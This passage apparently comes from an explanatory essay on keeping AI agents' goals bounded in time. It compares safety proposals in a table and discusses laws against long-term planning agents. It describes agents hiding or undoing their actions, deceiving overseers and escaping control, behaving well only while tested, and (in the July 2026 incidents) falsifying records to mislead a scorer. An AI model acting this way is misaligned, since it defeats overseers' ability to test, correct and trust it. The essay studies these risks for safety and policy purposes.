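The penalty also conflicts with a simple reading of the condition that nothing after the end counts. An agent indifferent to everything after five o'clock has no reason to clean up the programs it leaves running, so a safe objective should ignore later benefits but still penalize later damage. However, penalizing later damage gives the agent a reason to influence the future, even if only to undo or hide what it did.

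The table compares the proposals with the four conditions.

| Proposal | Nothing after the end counts | Every resource has a price, or the cap is in the goal | Limit and later runs out of reach | Training obeys the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed room | Yes | No, but the room contains little to acquire | Yes, as long as the room stays sealed | Yes for the ideal agent |
| Quantilizer | No | No | No | Depends on the trusted distribution |
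| Indifference to run length | No | No | No, but the agent won't pay to run longer | Trains the indifference directly |
| Low impact | No, it charges for later effects | Only if the impact measure detects their use | No, but tampering may count as impact | Leaves this open |

A developer could combine these approaches. For instance, an agent that doesn't care how long it runs could also pay for its computing, and MONA could keep its training from rewarding distant results. None of the experiments described here tested such a combination.

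### Restricting long-term planners by law

Michael Cohen, who helped design the closed room, later considered what governments should do about agents that can't be contained this way. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and tests are unlikely to reveal this because an agent that plans far enough ahead has a good reason to behave well while being tested. The paper also calls for mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build these agents.

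If Drexler is right that practical work consists of bounded tasks, customers would lose little under this law, because they could get what they need from other systems. But if Gwern is right about competition, the law would forbid something that companies badly want, and they would look for ways around it.

One way would be to build a long-term planner out of permitted parts, like the loop of one-hour planners and six-minute executors. Connecting the calls takes ordinary software and almost no computing, so controls on the resources needed to train a model wouldn't stop it. To prevent it, a law would also have to cover how operators restart and connect their agents.

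*Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously, because the amount of computing behind a model is a poor guide to what it can do at run time. This approach would cover the loop if regulators counted all its rounds as one sequence. But an agent can do serious harm in a short sequence, and many long ones are harmless, so regulators would also have to consider what the agent has access to.

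The agents in the July 2026 incidents had bounded tasks that ended within days, so a law against long-term planners might not have covered them. Tests did expose their behavior, which weakens the claim that testing can't work. But some of the agents falsified records to mislead a scorer that didn't exist, and a more capable agent might mislead a real one.
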